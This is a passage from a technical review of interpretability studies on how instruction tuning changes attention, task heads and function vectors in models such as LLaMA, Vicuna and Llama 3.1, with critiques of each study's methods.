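Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the attention weights of word i in the two models. D is zero if the weights are identical and grows as the differences between them increase. If a word's attention weights over three words are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one model and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the other, that word adds about 0.04 to D. Gao and colleagues call D the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the standard version compares each set of weights with the average of the two, and would give about 0.01 here. The paper's formula is more sensitive to words whose weight is close to zero in one of the models.

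A divergence has no natural threshold for "large", so their baseline was the divergence between two releases of Vicuna 13B, which share their training data and differ only slightly in separator tokens and in how the loss was computed. Of the four tuned models (Alpaca and Vicuna, each at 7B and 13B), only Vicuna 13B differed from LLaMA by more than this baseline, both on plain sentences and on sentences with an instruction in front. But increasing the model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed attention by more than the baseline in LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna.

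The yardstick is the divergence between two Vicunas that had nearly the same tuning. A tuned model that diverges from LLaMA by less than this can still have really changed. With only one pair of Vicunas, it is hard to know how typical the distance between them is. Tuning's changes to attention on plain text were not obviously improvements. In deeper layers, the tuned models' attention fitted three fixed patterns somewhat better than LLaMA's did: attending to the first word, the previous word, and the word itself.

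### How attention changes after an instruction

Gao and colleagues then recorded each model's attention within a sentence, first with the sentence alone and then with "Please translate this sentence into German:" or "Please paraphrase this sentence:" before it. In all three models, attention changed by more than the yardstick, especially in the shallower layers. So even LLaMA, which has had no instruction tuning, processes a sentence differently after a request. In deeper layers, the change shrinks in LLaMA but grows in Alpaca and Vicuna.

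As a control, they put five random words in front of the sentence ("Cigarette first steel convenience champion."). In most layers, the tuned models did not react to this prefix significantly more than LLaMA did, so their stronger reaction in deep layers isn't a response to any extra text at all. The control is imperfect because the random words don't form a sentence or refer to what follows. A prefix like "This sentence comes from a German textbook:" would test whether tuned models react specifically to requests or to any comment on the text.

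The result somewhat favors reweighting, since tuning seems to prolong a reaction that the base model already had. But averaging over heads can hide rewiring. Each layer of the 7B models has 32 heads, so if one head's weight on a word rises from 0.05 to 0.85, the layer's average rises by only 0.025. If two heads in a layer completely swap attention patterns, the average doesn't change.

The study also did not measure attention to the instruction. Gao and colleagues kept only the attention between words of the original sentence and rescaled it to sum to 1, which discards the instruction's share. Suppose a word in the base model gives 0.2 of its attention to the instruction and 0.4 to each of two words in the sentence, while in the tuned model it gives 0.6 to the instruction and 0.2 to each of the two words. After rescaling, each of the two words gets 0.5 in both models, so the divergence is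 zero even though attention to the instruction has tripled. The study did find that an instruction changes how the words after it attend to one another, and that in deep layers this effect is larger in tuned models. The recordings also stop before the model starts writing its response, which is when the instruction would matter most.

### Deep layers on prompts, low layers in the weights

Wu and colleagues found their effect on instruction verbs in the lowest quarter of the network, whereas Gao and colleagues found that tuned models stand out in the deep layers. Both studies used LLaMA and Vicuna, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain the difference.

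One explanation is that a change in a few heads in the lower layers alters the input to heads in the deeper layers, which then attend differently even if their own weights haven't changed. Measuring attention on prompts would show the change in the deeper layers, but analyzing the weights would show it only in the lower layers, where it began.

The two studies also cover different words. Wu and colleagues count pairs that contain the verb, while Gao and colleagues exclude the whole prefix, including the verb. A deep head could attend differently within the sentence because the model is preparing a translation, without any special relation to the word "translate". Gao and colleagues' measure also has less room to show a difference in the low layers, because LLaMA itself reacts strongly there. Since word embeddings describe deep heads poorly, Wu and colleagues could have missed a change in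 the deep layers' own weights.

Feeding the residual stream recorded in LLaMA into Vicuna's deep heads would show whether the change in attention on prompts comes from earlier layers or from the deep heads themselves.

### The chat template and attention to the user's text

Gao and colleagues used no chat template, although tuned models normally receive prompts with one. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that the template makes a considerable difference and lowers attention to the user's text.

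One study tested how well eight open models from five families could find a "needle", a sentence hidden in a long unrelated document. Most models did worse after instruction tuning when the prompt used the chat template. Without the template, the same tuned models recovered most or all of the loss. In the model with the largest drop, recall was 100% before tuning and 99% after tuning without the template, but only 85% with it. This suggests that tuning left the models' ability to retrieve the sentence largely intact, but the template interfered with it.

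To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues recorded attention at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces the first token of its answer. They separately summed the weights on the user's tokens and on the assistant's tokens (a short opening of the answer that they had supplied). They excluded the template's markers and rescaled the remaining weights, so that attention to the markers could not lower the user's share. In every model, adding the template reduced attention to the user's tokens and increased attention to the assistant's.

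This is at most indirect evidence about attention to the instruction. The user's tokens include both the question and the document, which could be thousands of tokens long, so attention to the question could have risen while the total fell. The study also compares two formats in the same tuned model and doesn't report the base models' attention.

The choice of head may exaggerate the fall. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues took one middle layer and selected the head that attended most to the user's tokens when the template was absent. The top head among several dozen often ranks first partly by chance, so it will tend to score lower in any other condition. If the template shifted retrieval to a neighbouring head, the measurement would also show a loss of attention, even though retrieval was still happening. Reporting the highest-scoring head in each condition separately would avoid this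 bias.

Even so, the recall scores show that the same weights can produce different behaviour depending on a few marker tokens. So a study that leaves out the template to give base and instruct models the same input also removes a signal that activates part of what the tuned model learned.

### Attention to context can rise and then fall during tuning

Comparing a model only before and after tuning can also miss what happens in between. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tested models repeatedly during instruction tuning. The study used passages that contradict what a model learned in pretraining, such as a fictional history in which the capital of France is Lyon, and counted how often the model answered from the passage. In these studies, "context" means such supplied material, not the instruction or question.

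Llama 2 7B's reliance on context rose from 30% to 60% during tuning, then fell to about 35%, while its scores on standard tests kept improving. Comparing the first and last checkpoints would have shown only a gain of about five points. The same pattern appeared with three tuning datasets and in two other model families, Mistral and Pythia.

On questions about fictional world events, attention to the passage, averaged over all layers of a Llama 7B model, also rose and then fell during tuning. Goyal and colleagues make no causal claim about this, and they did not measure attention to the question separately. One of their behavioural tests, however, does concern the instruction. The model is told to write a phrase that ends in "heavy" and is given the start of a famous saying, "Absence makes the heart grow", which normally ends in "fonder". Accuracy on such items rose from 40% to 70% early in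 tuning and then declined. More instruction tuning therefore doesn't always make a model follow the wording of an instruction more closely, at least where that wording conflicts with something the model has memorized.

Goyal and colleagues attribute the decline to training examples whose context repeats what the model already knows. Early in tuning, the largest errors come from examples that the model cannot answer without the context, so training pushes it to use the context. Once those errors have shrunk, examples with redundant context dominate, and the model can reduce its remaining loss on them by relying on memory. They derived this sequence for a one-layer transformer. They also ruled out two simpler explanations by experiment, since the decline persisted when they removed training examples that mentioned the countries or capitals in the test, and when they trained only on examples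 that came with a context.

Goyal and colleagues also tried updating only the query and key matrices during tuning, which lets heads change where they attend but not what they pass on. They report that this improved reliance on context for some tasks but could lower scores on standard tests. They explain that the value matrices can learn additional facts if they are updated too. This suggests that part of the decline in reliance on context comes from changes in what heads pass on, which attention weights wouldn't reveal.

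### How the training data affects attention

If the composition of the data causes these changes, different data should produce different attention. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* by tuning the same base models in two ways, once on examples with a relevant passage and once on examples without one. For each token of a response, they recorded which part of the input received the most attention. The figures are for Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with a supplied passage.

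| Most-attended part | Tuned without context | Tuned with context |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied context | 23.6% | 60.6% |
| The model's own response so far | 51.1% | 31.7% |
| Other text | 25.3% | 7.7% |

The model tuned without context attended most often to its own output, and the model tuned with context attended most often to the passage. Because the two models started from the same weights, the difference must come from the tuning. Instruction tuning therefore does not have a single effect on attention.

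The question has no category of its own and presumably belongs to "other text". If so, it was the most-attended part less often in the model that made better use of the passage. But the question may still have received as much attention, because each token counts only toward the part it attends to most. For example, if the question's weight stays at 0.4 while the passage's rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the response's falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the question drops out of first place. The comparison also has no base model, so it is unclear which of the two kinds of tuning moved attention further from its starting point.

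The position of the passage also matters for the comparison with Wang and colleagues' findings. During training, Lee and colleagues placed it in the assistant's turn, directly before the response. An earlier paper on the same experiments, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), reports that this worked as well as or better than placing it in the user's turn. A model can thus learn to attend strongly to a passage in its own turn and still give little attention to material in the user's turn.

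The two models also diverge early in the network. Lee and colleagues compared each model's internal vectors with and without the passage. In the model tuned without context, the two sets of vectors were similar at all depths (0.83 on average, where 1 means they point in the same direction). In the other model, similarity averaged 0.55 and fell to about 0.3 in the first layers. This fits the view that a change in early layers can alter the input to every later layer.

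Wang and colleagues' evidence also points to the training data. They scored training examples by how much a tuned model attended to the user's text while responding, measured at the middle-layer head that attended to it most. At a threshold of 0.6, 10% of the instructions in Vicuna's training conversations counted as context-dependent, compared with 18% and 23% in two other datasets. They then added a marker to these instructions before tuning. With the Vicuna data, this raised Llama 2 7B's recall of the hidden sentence from 34% to 70% when the marker was also present at test time. But the model's score on MT-Bench, a general test of chat responses, fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

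Using the context and following the instruction are therefore separate skills, and training one can harm the other. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), further tuning Vicuna 7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made its answers more faithful to that text but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. The scores also fell in a comparison limited to responses of similar length. Increased attention to the whole prompt is thus weak evidence that a model follows the instruction more closely.

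The pattern persists in more recent models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with varying amounts of context, on questions from health, economics, law and psychology. More context in training improved accuracy when a test question came with supporting text, but generally reduced it when the text was missing or misleading. These results are behavioural, but they are what one would expect if training with context makes models rely on it more.

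Tuning may do this by adjusting an existing mechanism. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder et al., 2025) identified a set of directions in a fine-tuned model's internal vectors that controls whether the model answers from the context or from prior knowledge. The same directions worked in the base model and the ordinary instruct model of that family. This supports the idea that tuning reweights an existing mechanism for choosing between context and memory, although instruction following could use a different mechanism.

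### Which words of an instruction matter

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, examined the words of the instruction more directly. They studied instruct models that accept images and text, mainly Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Each prompt contained an image and a passage that supported different answers, plus an instruction telling the model which source to follow. The study can show which attention links a tuned model needs, but not whether tuning raises attention to the instruction, because it did not compare base and tuned models.

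Zhang and colleagues cut a link by setting the attention scores between two groups of tokens to minus infinity in all heads of three neighbouring layers, so that one group receives no attention from the other. They then measured how the cut changed the model's probabilities for the two competing answers. A negative value means that the cut moved probability away from the answer the instruction called for.

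Blocking the answer from attending directly to the image or passage had little effect, but blocking the instruction's tokens from doing so had a large negative effect. The relevant information seems to move first to the instruction's positions and from there to the answer. When Zhang and colleagues instead blocked the answer's attention to the instruction in deep layers, the model followed the instruction far less often.

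They then divided the instruction into words that specify the source to follow and words that specify a format, such as "Answer the question with a single word". Blocking attention from the source words to the image and passage substantially harmed performance, while blocking it from the format words had little effect. This held when the two groups swapped places, so the source words don't matter merely because they are near the answer.

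The contrast isn't very surprising, because the measure compares only the two candidate answers, and format words have no bearing on which of them is right. A model also doesn't need to look at an image to know that it should answer in one word. A fairer test of the format words would cut the answer's attention to them and check whether the answer still has the right format. The experiment does show that a model doesn't use all instruction tokens in the same way, so an average over the whole instruction can hide a large change in attention to the few words that define the task.

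Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer responses. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to caption images while misleading text was present, and scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. Cutting the caption's direct attention to the image in layers 14 to 16 hardly changed the score, from 18.6 to 18.4. Cutting the instruction's attention to the image reduced it to 0.8.

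In shallow layers, the vectors at the instruction's positions did not yet favour either answer. In deep layers, when the model followed the instruction, they favoured the answer it went on to give over 95% of the time. Disabling the small group of deep heads that drove this choice, about 5% of all heads, lowered the rate at which the model followed instructions to use the text by around 60%, while disabling the same number of random heads had little effect. If tuning strengthened heads of this kind in text models, that could explain the lasting reaction Gao and colleagues found in deep layers.

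Prompt order limits this comparison because tokens cannot attend to later ones. Zhang and colleagues placed the instruction after the material, so the instruction's tokens could collect information from it. Gao and colleagues placed the instruction before the sentence, so it could only have an influence if later tokens attended back to it. Tuning could therefore strengthen different links depending on where instructions usually appear in the training data.

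### Whether attention weights explain outputs

All studies that record attention face an older objection that a model's attention weights may explain little about why it gave an output. Jain and Wallace made this case in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as text classification and question answering. Attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes without that word. For many inputs, they could also find a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, so they argued that neither set could be called the reason for it.

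Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights separately for each input, with the rest of the network held fixed. A real model has much less freedom because it must compute its attention weights for all inputs from one set of parameters. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to predict the same outputs with different attention, the alternative weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. The original weights were also more useful than the alternatives when transferred to a simpler model. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. But they agreed that attention explains little in some cases, because on several datasets a model with equal weights on all words did nearly as well.

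The dispute only partly applies to transformers. The networks in these papers had a single attention layer close to the output, whereas LLaMA 7B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, and later layers can amplify, cancel or leave unused a head's output. This makes it even harder to infer the cause of an output from one head's attention weights. But comparing base and tuned models requires less than explaining a particular output, because a reliable difference in attention on identical input is a real change in the computation, whether or not it affects the response.

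In Wang and colleagues' tests on documents of up to 4,000 tokens, several models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, found the hidden sentence every time with the chat template, even though the template had visibly reduced their attention to the user's text. Two Llama 2 models did make errors, and manually raising their attention to the user's text recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, which multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, would remove one source of error. Gao and colleagues mention this and similar measures but use raw weights, because the model computes them and they already correlate with human eye movements during reading. Raw weights are reasonable for comparing models with human readers, but less so for measuring how much information an instruction supplies. The correction could also matter for Wang and colleagues'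 shares of attention, which include the start token. If the vectors from that token are short, as they were for separators in BERT, a large shift of weight to or from it would change the head's output little.

Cutting attention, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids having to interpret weights, because it removes everything that passes along a link. But a model without some of its links may fail simply because its internal state has become abnormal. The cut had little effect for format words, so this is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures they observed. The same method could compare a base model with its tuned version on identical prompts. If cutting the response's attention to "translate" did much more damage in the tuned model, that would be better evidence than a rise in attention weight that the tuned model depends more on the verb.

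## Which heads carry an instructed task before and after tuning

Cutting attention shows which links a model depends on. Researchers can also identify the heads whose outputs make a model perform the requested task, and check whether those heads are the same in the base and instruct models. Two groups have done this with different definitions of a task head, and their results seem to disagree.

### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

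A function vector makes a model perform a task when researchers add it to the residual stream. Todd and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024, extracted such vectors from demonstrations, which are prompts that show a task through examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:". Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They used 50 simple tasks, including antonyms, plurals and single-word translation, and 12 models of one to eight billion parameters. The procedure has five steps:

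1. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, sees examples of a task and writes many candidate instructions for it. For each model under study, the researchers keep the five instructions that give the highest accuracy.
2. They run the model on 100 prompts that combine these instructions with a question, using only prompts that the model answers correctly. They record each head's output at the last token of the prompt and average it over the prompts. The average keeps what the prompts share, which is the task, and blurs the individual answers.
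3. They replace the instruction with uninformative text, so the prompt no longer specifies the task.
4. In 25 of these uninformative prompts, they replace one head's output with its average from step 2 and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes.
5. They average the scores over tasks and select the 20 heads with the highest scores. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

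The score in step 4 is the causal indirect effect of head h:

CIE(h) = P(y | p̃, with h set to h̄ₜ) − P(y | p̃)

Here p̃ is the uninformative prompt, y is the first token of the correct answer, and h̄ₜ is the head's average output on task t. Suppose the task is antonyms, the question is "hot", and the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.02 after an uninformative prompt. If inserting one head's average output raises this to 0.03, the head scores 0.01 on that prompt. This is activation patching into a corrupted run, so it tests whether the head's output is sufficient, not whether it is necessary.

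The uninformative text determines what a head has to supply. Davidson and colleagues used three kinds, all similar to the real instruction in length and in probability under the model. For "Create an opposing term", the replacements are a string of unrelated tokens such as "cabbage(path_info ===", a Wikipedia fragment such as "Based in Toledo ,", and an instruction for another task, such as "Provide the plural version". The first two contain no request, so a head that only signals "there is a request to carry out" could score well against them. That head should add little when the prompt already contains a different request. The top heads were similar with all three kinds, so the researchers averaged the scores. They suggest that the remaining differences could help separate heads that signal the presence of a task from heads that identify it.

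To test a function vector, they gave the model a question without an instruction and added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. This raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Real instructions still work better, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averages 85% with them.

### Instructions and demonstrations use mostly different heads

In Llama 3.2 3B, 7 of the top 20 heads for instructions are also among the top 20 for demonstrations, a head overlap of 0.21. In Llama 3.1 8B, 4 heads are in both sets, an overlap of 0.11. Both overlaps are low but well above chance, since two random sets of 20 heads from either model would share fewer than one head on average.

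Instructed tasks also involve more heads than demonstrated ones. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the top 20 demonstration heads have an average score of about 0.015, compared with 0.007 for the top 20 instruction heads. Many heads have similarly low scores, so the cutoff at 20 is somewhat arbitrary. But the lists seem fairly stable, because they changed little between short and long instructions.

Davidson and colleagues then took the heads found with one type of prompt and summed those heads' average outputs on the other type. Instruction heads' outputs on demonstration prompts mostly gave better vectors than demonstration heads' outputs on instruction prompts. The individual scores fit this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where instruction heads score 0.0037 on demonstration prompts and demonstration heads score 0.0019 on instruction prompts.

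The researchers conclude that models infer a task from instructions partly with heads that play a minor role in inferring it from demonstrations. Base models are already good at learning from demonstrations, so tuning may have drawn on heads that were already in use. This would be a form of reweighting, but confirming it requires tracking the same heads through tuning.

### Earlier heads and stronger effects after tuning

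In the base models, the heads that appear only on the instruction list are on average several layers deeper than the demonstration heads, but in the instruct models the two groups are at almost the same depth. The demonstration heads show no similar change. Tuning doesn't change the number of heads common to both lists, nor does it make those heads' outputs for instructions and demonstrations more alike. Davidson and colleagues infer that post-training leaves the demonstration heads largely unchanged and induces an "alternative task inference mechanism".

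This is only indirect evidence of rewiring. The paper reports how many heads instructions and demonstrations share within each model, but not how many instruction heads a base model shares with its instruct version. A change in average depth can come from a few heads near the cutoff. In a list of 16 instruction-only heads, replacing five heads in layer 24 with five in layer 14 lowers the average by about three layers, even though the other 11 stay the same.

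The strength of the heads' effects also appears to change. The table gives the average causal indirect effect of each model's top 20 heads, measured on the type of prompt used to identify them.

| Model | Instruction heads | Demonstration heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.0036 | 0.0139 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 0.0072 | 0.0256 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0028 | 0.0136 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.0067 | 0.0147 |

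The instruction heads' average effect at least doubles after tuning in both models. In the 8B model, the demonstration heads hardly change, so the increase is specific to instructions. In the 3B model, the demonstration heads' effect also nearly doubles, which suggests a more general change. Each model has its own list of top heads, so these averages can't show how much of the increase comes from old heads growing stronger and how much from new heads entering the list.

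The base models could already do most of these tasks when instructed. With the five best instructions for each model, average accuracy was 77% for base Llama 3.1 8B and 85% for its instruct version. The gap was larger for Llama 2 7B (58% and 77%) and very small for OLMo 2 7B (82% and 84%). The experiments therefore mostly show how tuning changes the handling of instructions that a model can already follow. They provide less evidence about requests that base models usually fail, such as those that call for a long, well-organized answer.

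Davidson and colleagues relate the instruction heads they found to Wu and colleagues' claim that tuning changes how models process the words that convey an instruction. If that is right, they write, the heads "should strongly respond to these tokens". They did not test this, and their scores can't settle it because they measure a head's output at the last token of the prompt, not where the head attends. A head at that position could attend directly to a verb such as "translate", or to a later token where other heads have already gathered the instruction. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) finds instruction vectors at one such token, the last token of the instruction. To distinguish these cases, one could record where the 20 heads attend in both versions of a model, then block their attention to the verb alone.

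### Transferring instruction vectors to base models

Davidson and colleagues also tested whether base models can use function vectors from instruct models, by adding vectors from five instruct models to the corresponding base models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B, accuracy without an instruction rose substantially, almost to the level that the same vectors reach in the instruct models. In the two Llama 3.2 models, the effect was minimal or slightly negative. Those two models are distilled, meaning they learned partly from the outputs of larger models, but Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether this explains the exception.

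Where the transfer works, the base model's later layers can already turn a task signal into the right answer, so tuning didn't need to build the part of the network that executes these tasks. This favours reweighting in the later layers, but leaves open how tuning improved the signal. Earlier components might strengthen a signal that the base model already has, or they might produce the signal by a new route.

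In base Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors transferred from the instruct model may help partly because of the layer where they are inserted. The base model's own instruction vectors worked best when inserted after layer 15, but the main comparison used layer 11. The instruct model's vectors might suit layer 11 better because they come from earlier heads. But they also helped when each model used its best layer, so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

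OLMo 2's developers released a checkpoint after each training stage, so the effects of the stages can be separated. Instruction vectors improved after supervised instruction tuning and again after preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, so instruction tuning alone accounts for only part of the improvement. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

The vectors improved, but the model became only slightly better at these tasks. With real instructions, average accuracy was 82.4% in the base model, 83.9% after supervised tuning, 83.2% after preference tuning and 83.6% in the final model. After tuning, the top 20 heads' outputs at the last token seem to contain more of the information that the model needs. Before tuning, more of this information may have travelled through other heads or feed-forward networks.

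In OLMo, the demonstration heads' average score among the top 20 was 2.1 times that of the instruction heads in the base model and 2.5 times after supervised tuning. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio fell from 4.8 to 2.2 between the base and instruct versions. So instruction vectors can improve without instruction heads getting stronger relative to demonstration heads.

### Heads whose outputs name the task

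Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, identify task heads by reading their outputs as words, a technique called the logit lens. They multiply a head's output at the last token by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into next-word scores, and list the ten highest-scoring tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one head in layer 16 produces "cities" and "towns" when the task is to name a capital, "companies" when it is to name a product's maker, and "countries" when it is to say where a national park is.

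Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a prepared list of words that describe the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. It qualifies for a style of prompt, either instructions or demonstrations, if it qualifies on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. The study covers 17 simple tasks, many also used in the function-vector study. On average, 73% of a task's lexical heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are common to both styles.

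The criteria are lenient, and the word lists depend partly on judgement. To check the lists, the researchers had three other language models write their own, which led to comparable sets of heads. The method also misses any head whose task signal doesn't correspond to words, which is a harder problem.

To test what the heads do, Yang and colleagues averaged their outputs over prompts such as "The capital city of Japan is", multiplied the averages by a constant, and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. The results were similar whether the outputs came from instructions or from demonstrations. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not produce the same effect, so the improvement depends on the content of the outputs, not just their size.

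Amplification makes these results harder to interpret, because it can show what a head is able to cause rather than what it normally causes. In one experiment, the researchers amplified the heads that decode to "Python" while the model was completing JavaScript code. The model continued in JavaScript with a small multiplier, switched to Python 90% of the time with a moderate one, and only repeated the word "Python" with a very large one.

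Within a single model, lexical heads behave much as expected from reweighting. When a prompt leads to a correct answer, more lexical heads are active and their output vectors are longer. As examples are added to the prompt, the number of active heads or the length of their outputs rises with accuracy for 14 of the 17 tasks. Amplifying these heads also corrects the answers to some failed prompts. When it does, more of the heads that retrieve specific facts, such as "Tokyo" for "Japan", produce the right answer. Lexical heads thus seem to specify the kind of answer needed, and the retrieval heads supply the answer.

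An appendix compares base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The base models already have lexical task heads, though fewer than the instruct models for most tasks. The two versions' heads largely overlap, but the text gives no average for the overlap. Amplifying the heads has a comparable effect on failed prompts in both versions.

These results fit reweighting well. The additional heads in the instruct models are not evidence against it, since a head that names the task on 8% of prompts before tuning and 12% afterwards would count as new. The reported comparison covers the number, location and effect of the heads, but not how strongly each one responds to the same prompt in the two models. Measuring that would show whether tuning, like a clearer prompt, lets a short instruction activate heads that the base model activates only after several examples.

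### Why the two methods find different heads

Yang and colleagues also compared their lexical heads with the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found little overlap. The apparent disagreement between the studies therefore arises mainly because they examine different heads.

| | Davidson and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a head a task head | Its average output makes the correct answer more likely | Its output decodes to words that describe the task |
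| Number of lists | One list of 20 heads for all tasks | A separate list for each task |
| Main causal test | Insert one head's output at a time to score it | Insert the outputs of all the task's heads together, often amplified |
| Instructions and demonstrations | 4 to 7 of 20 heads in common in the main models | 73% of heads in common on average |
| Base and instruct models | Instruction heads are in earlier layers after tuning | Heads largely overlap, with more of them after tuning for most tasks |

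Averaging scores over tasks favours heads that are useful for many of them. Suppose a head writes "French" in translation tasks and scores 0.05 on two of the 50 tasks and zero on the rest. Its average is 0.002, well below the 0.0067 average of the top 20 instruction heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so it would probably not make the top 20. A lexical search would find it easily. A head that helps with every task by writing an abstract signal would rank highly by causal effect, but its output might not decode to any recognizable word. Scoring heads one at a time can also miss lexical heads that influence the retrieval heads only as a group.

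Both findings could therefore be true of the same model. Tuning may leave the heads that name a task mostly in place while changing which other heads bring information about the task to the end of the prompt. The evidence for the first part is more direct, because Yang and colleagues compare the same kind of head in base and instruct models. Testing the second part would require measuring how much the instruction heads of base and instruct models overlap, and comparing that with the overlap between two lists from the same model, each based on half of the tasks. If the base and instruct lists overlapped at least as much as the two lists from the same model, there would be little reason to infer a new mechanism.

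### How head activity changes during fine-tuning

Both studies compare finished models. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) instead tracked attention heads during training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OPT 6.7B separately on datasets for mathematics, coding and reasoning about everyday situations. Each dataset covers a narrower range of tasks than general instruction tuning, which mixes many kinds of request.

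They estimated each head's influence with gradients:

A(h) = (1/N) Σᵢ Γₕᵀ · ∂L(xᵢ)/∂Γₕ

Γₕ contains the head's attention weights, L(xᵢ) is the loss on example i, and N is the number of examples. The formula multiplies attention weights by the loss's sensitivity to them, which approximates how much the loss would change if all the head's attention weights grew or shrank by the same proportion. A head with large weights scores low if changing those weights has no effect on the loss. The set of scores for all heads is the model's activation pattern on a task.

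Before fine-tuning, a few heads dominated these patterns. Zhao and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all heads contribute equally and approaches 1 if a single head contributes everything. After fine-tuning, it fell from 0.50 to 0.33 in Llama 3, from 0.48 to 0.38 in Gemma and from 0.42 to 0.38 in OPT. Patterns for different tasks also became less similar. They conclude that fine-tuning selectively activates the heads relevant to a task.

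The lower Gini coefficient shows that influence became more evenly spread across heads, not that heads became more active, because the coefficient stays the same if every head's influence doubles or halves. The more even spread might result from a better fit to the data. Once a model makes smaller errors on a task, the loss may depend less on the heads that used to dominate, which flattens the pattern without any other heads becoming active. The falling similarity between tasks is therefore better evidence of specialization, though the paper did not examine in detail how the activity of individual heads affects performance.

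Zhao and colleagues also looked at tasks that combine skills. For solving mathematics problems by writing code, a weighted sum of the pattern changes from an elementary mathematics dataset and a coding dataset explained 97% of the variance in the change across heads. A similar test on instructions requiring both logical reasoning and programming gave 95%. These results fit the idea that tuning combines existing abilities, but a few heads have extreme values and can account for most of the variance. The high percentages could therefore mean that fine-tuning changes the same few heads on every task, and they provide little information about the other heads.

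The patterns changed quickly in the first steps of training. They changed more in OPT, the weakest of the three models, than in Llama 3 or Gemma, especially on difficult mathematics. The researchers suggest that a model with more relevant knowledge from pretraining needs less adjustment. Rapid change fits reweighting better than it fits building new mechanisms, but it isn't conclusive, because a few steps could also redirect a connection.

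As a practical test, they used the patterns to choose preparatory training data for a Chinese mathematics benchmark. Llama 3 8B scored 52.3% after training on 100 examples from the benchmark and 55.0% with the preparatory data added, a difference of about seven of the 258 test questions. The gain was larger for the original Llama 7B, from 31.8% to 36.8%. The patterns contain some useful information about tasks, but these results don't establish that the heads they highlight cause the improvement.

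### Whether all instructions rely on one mechanism

If tuning built a general instruction-following mechanism, different kinds of instruction should share it. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) looked for such a mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 2B IT and Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct. They used nine kinds of instruction, including writing a given number of words, avoiding a word, producing valid JSON (a data format), and using a formal tone. For each kind, they trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal vectors, to predict whether a response satisfied the instruction. They also trained a general probe on all nine kinds together.

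The table gives average accuracy over all layers, positions and types of probe, where guessing would give 0.50. The second column averages the nine specialist results.

| Model | Specialist probes, average | Specialist probes, range | General probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.75 | 0.66–0.84 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.69–0.82 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 0.60–0.84 | 0.63 |

Rocchetti and Ferrara take the general probe's lower accuracy as evidence against a universal mechanism. But the gap is modest, and in all three models the general probe beats the specialist probe on the task of writing about a given topic. General probing is also harder because one classifier must cover nine tasks, so the general probe could do worse even if the model had a common signal for "the instruction is satisfied" alongside signals specific to each task.

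Their other tests are more informative. Probes trained on one task usually worked poorly on unrelated tasks, though some transferred well between related ones. The researchers also removed the directions in the model's vectors that one task's probe relied on, and measured the damage to another task's probe:

normalized drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

A drop of 0.5, such as a fall in accuracy from 0.9 to 0.7, means the probe has lost half its advantage over guessing. Most pairs of tasks showed little dependence on each other, and removing the general probe's directions hardly affected most specialists. This is decent evidence that the information the probes use is mostly task-specific. But the intervention measures damage to the probes, not to the model's own responses, so it can't establish which information the model uses to follow an instruction.

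Rocchetti and Ferrara also argue that models monitor instructions while they write and do not plan compliance in advance. Probe accuracy is close to 0.50 before the response begins, and it rises during the response. Their design can't support this conclusion, because they collected the responses beforehand from several models and text collections and then fed them to the model under study. Before the first word of such a response, nothing in the model's input shows whether the response will satisfy the instruction, so the probes would be near chance at that point even if the model planned its own responses.

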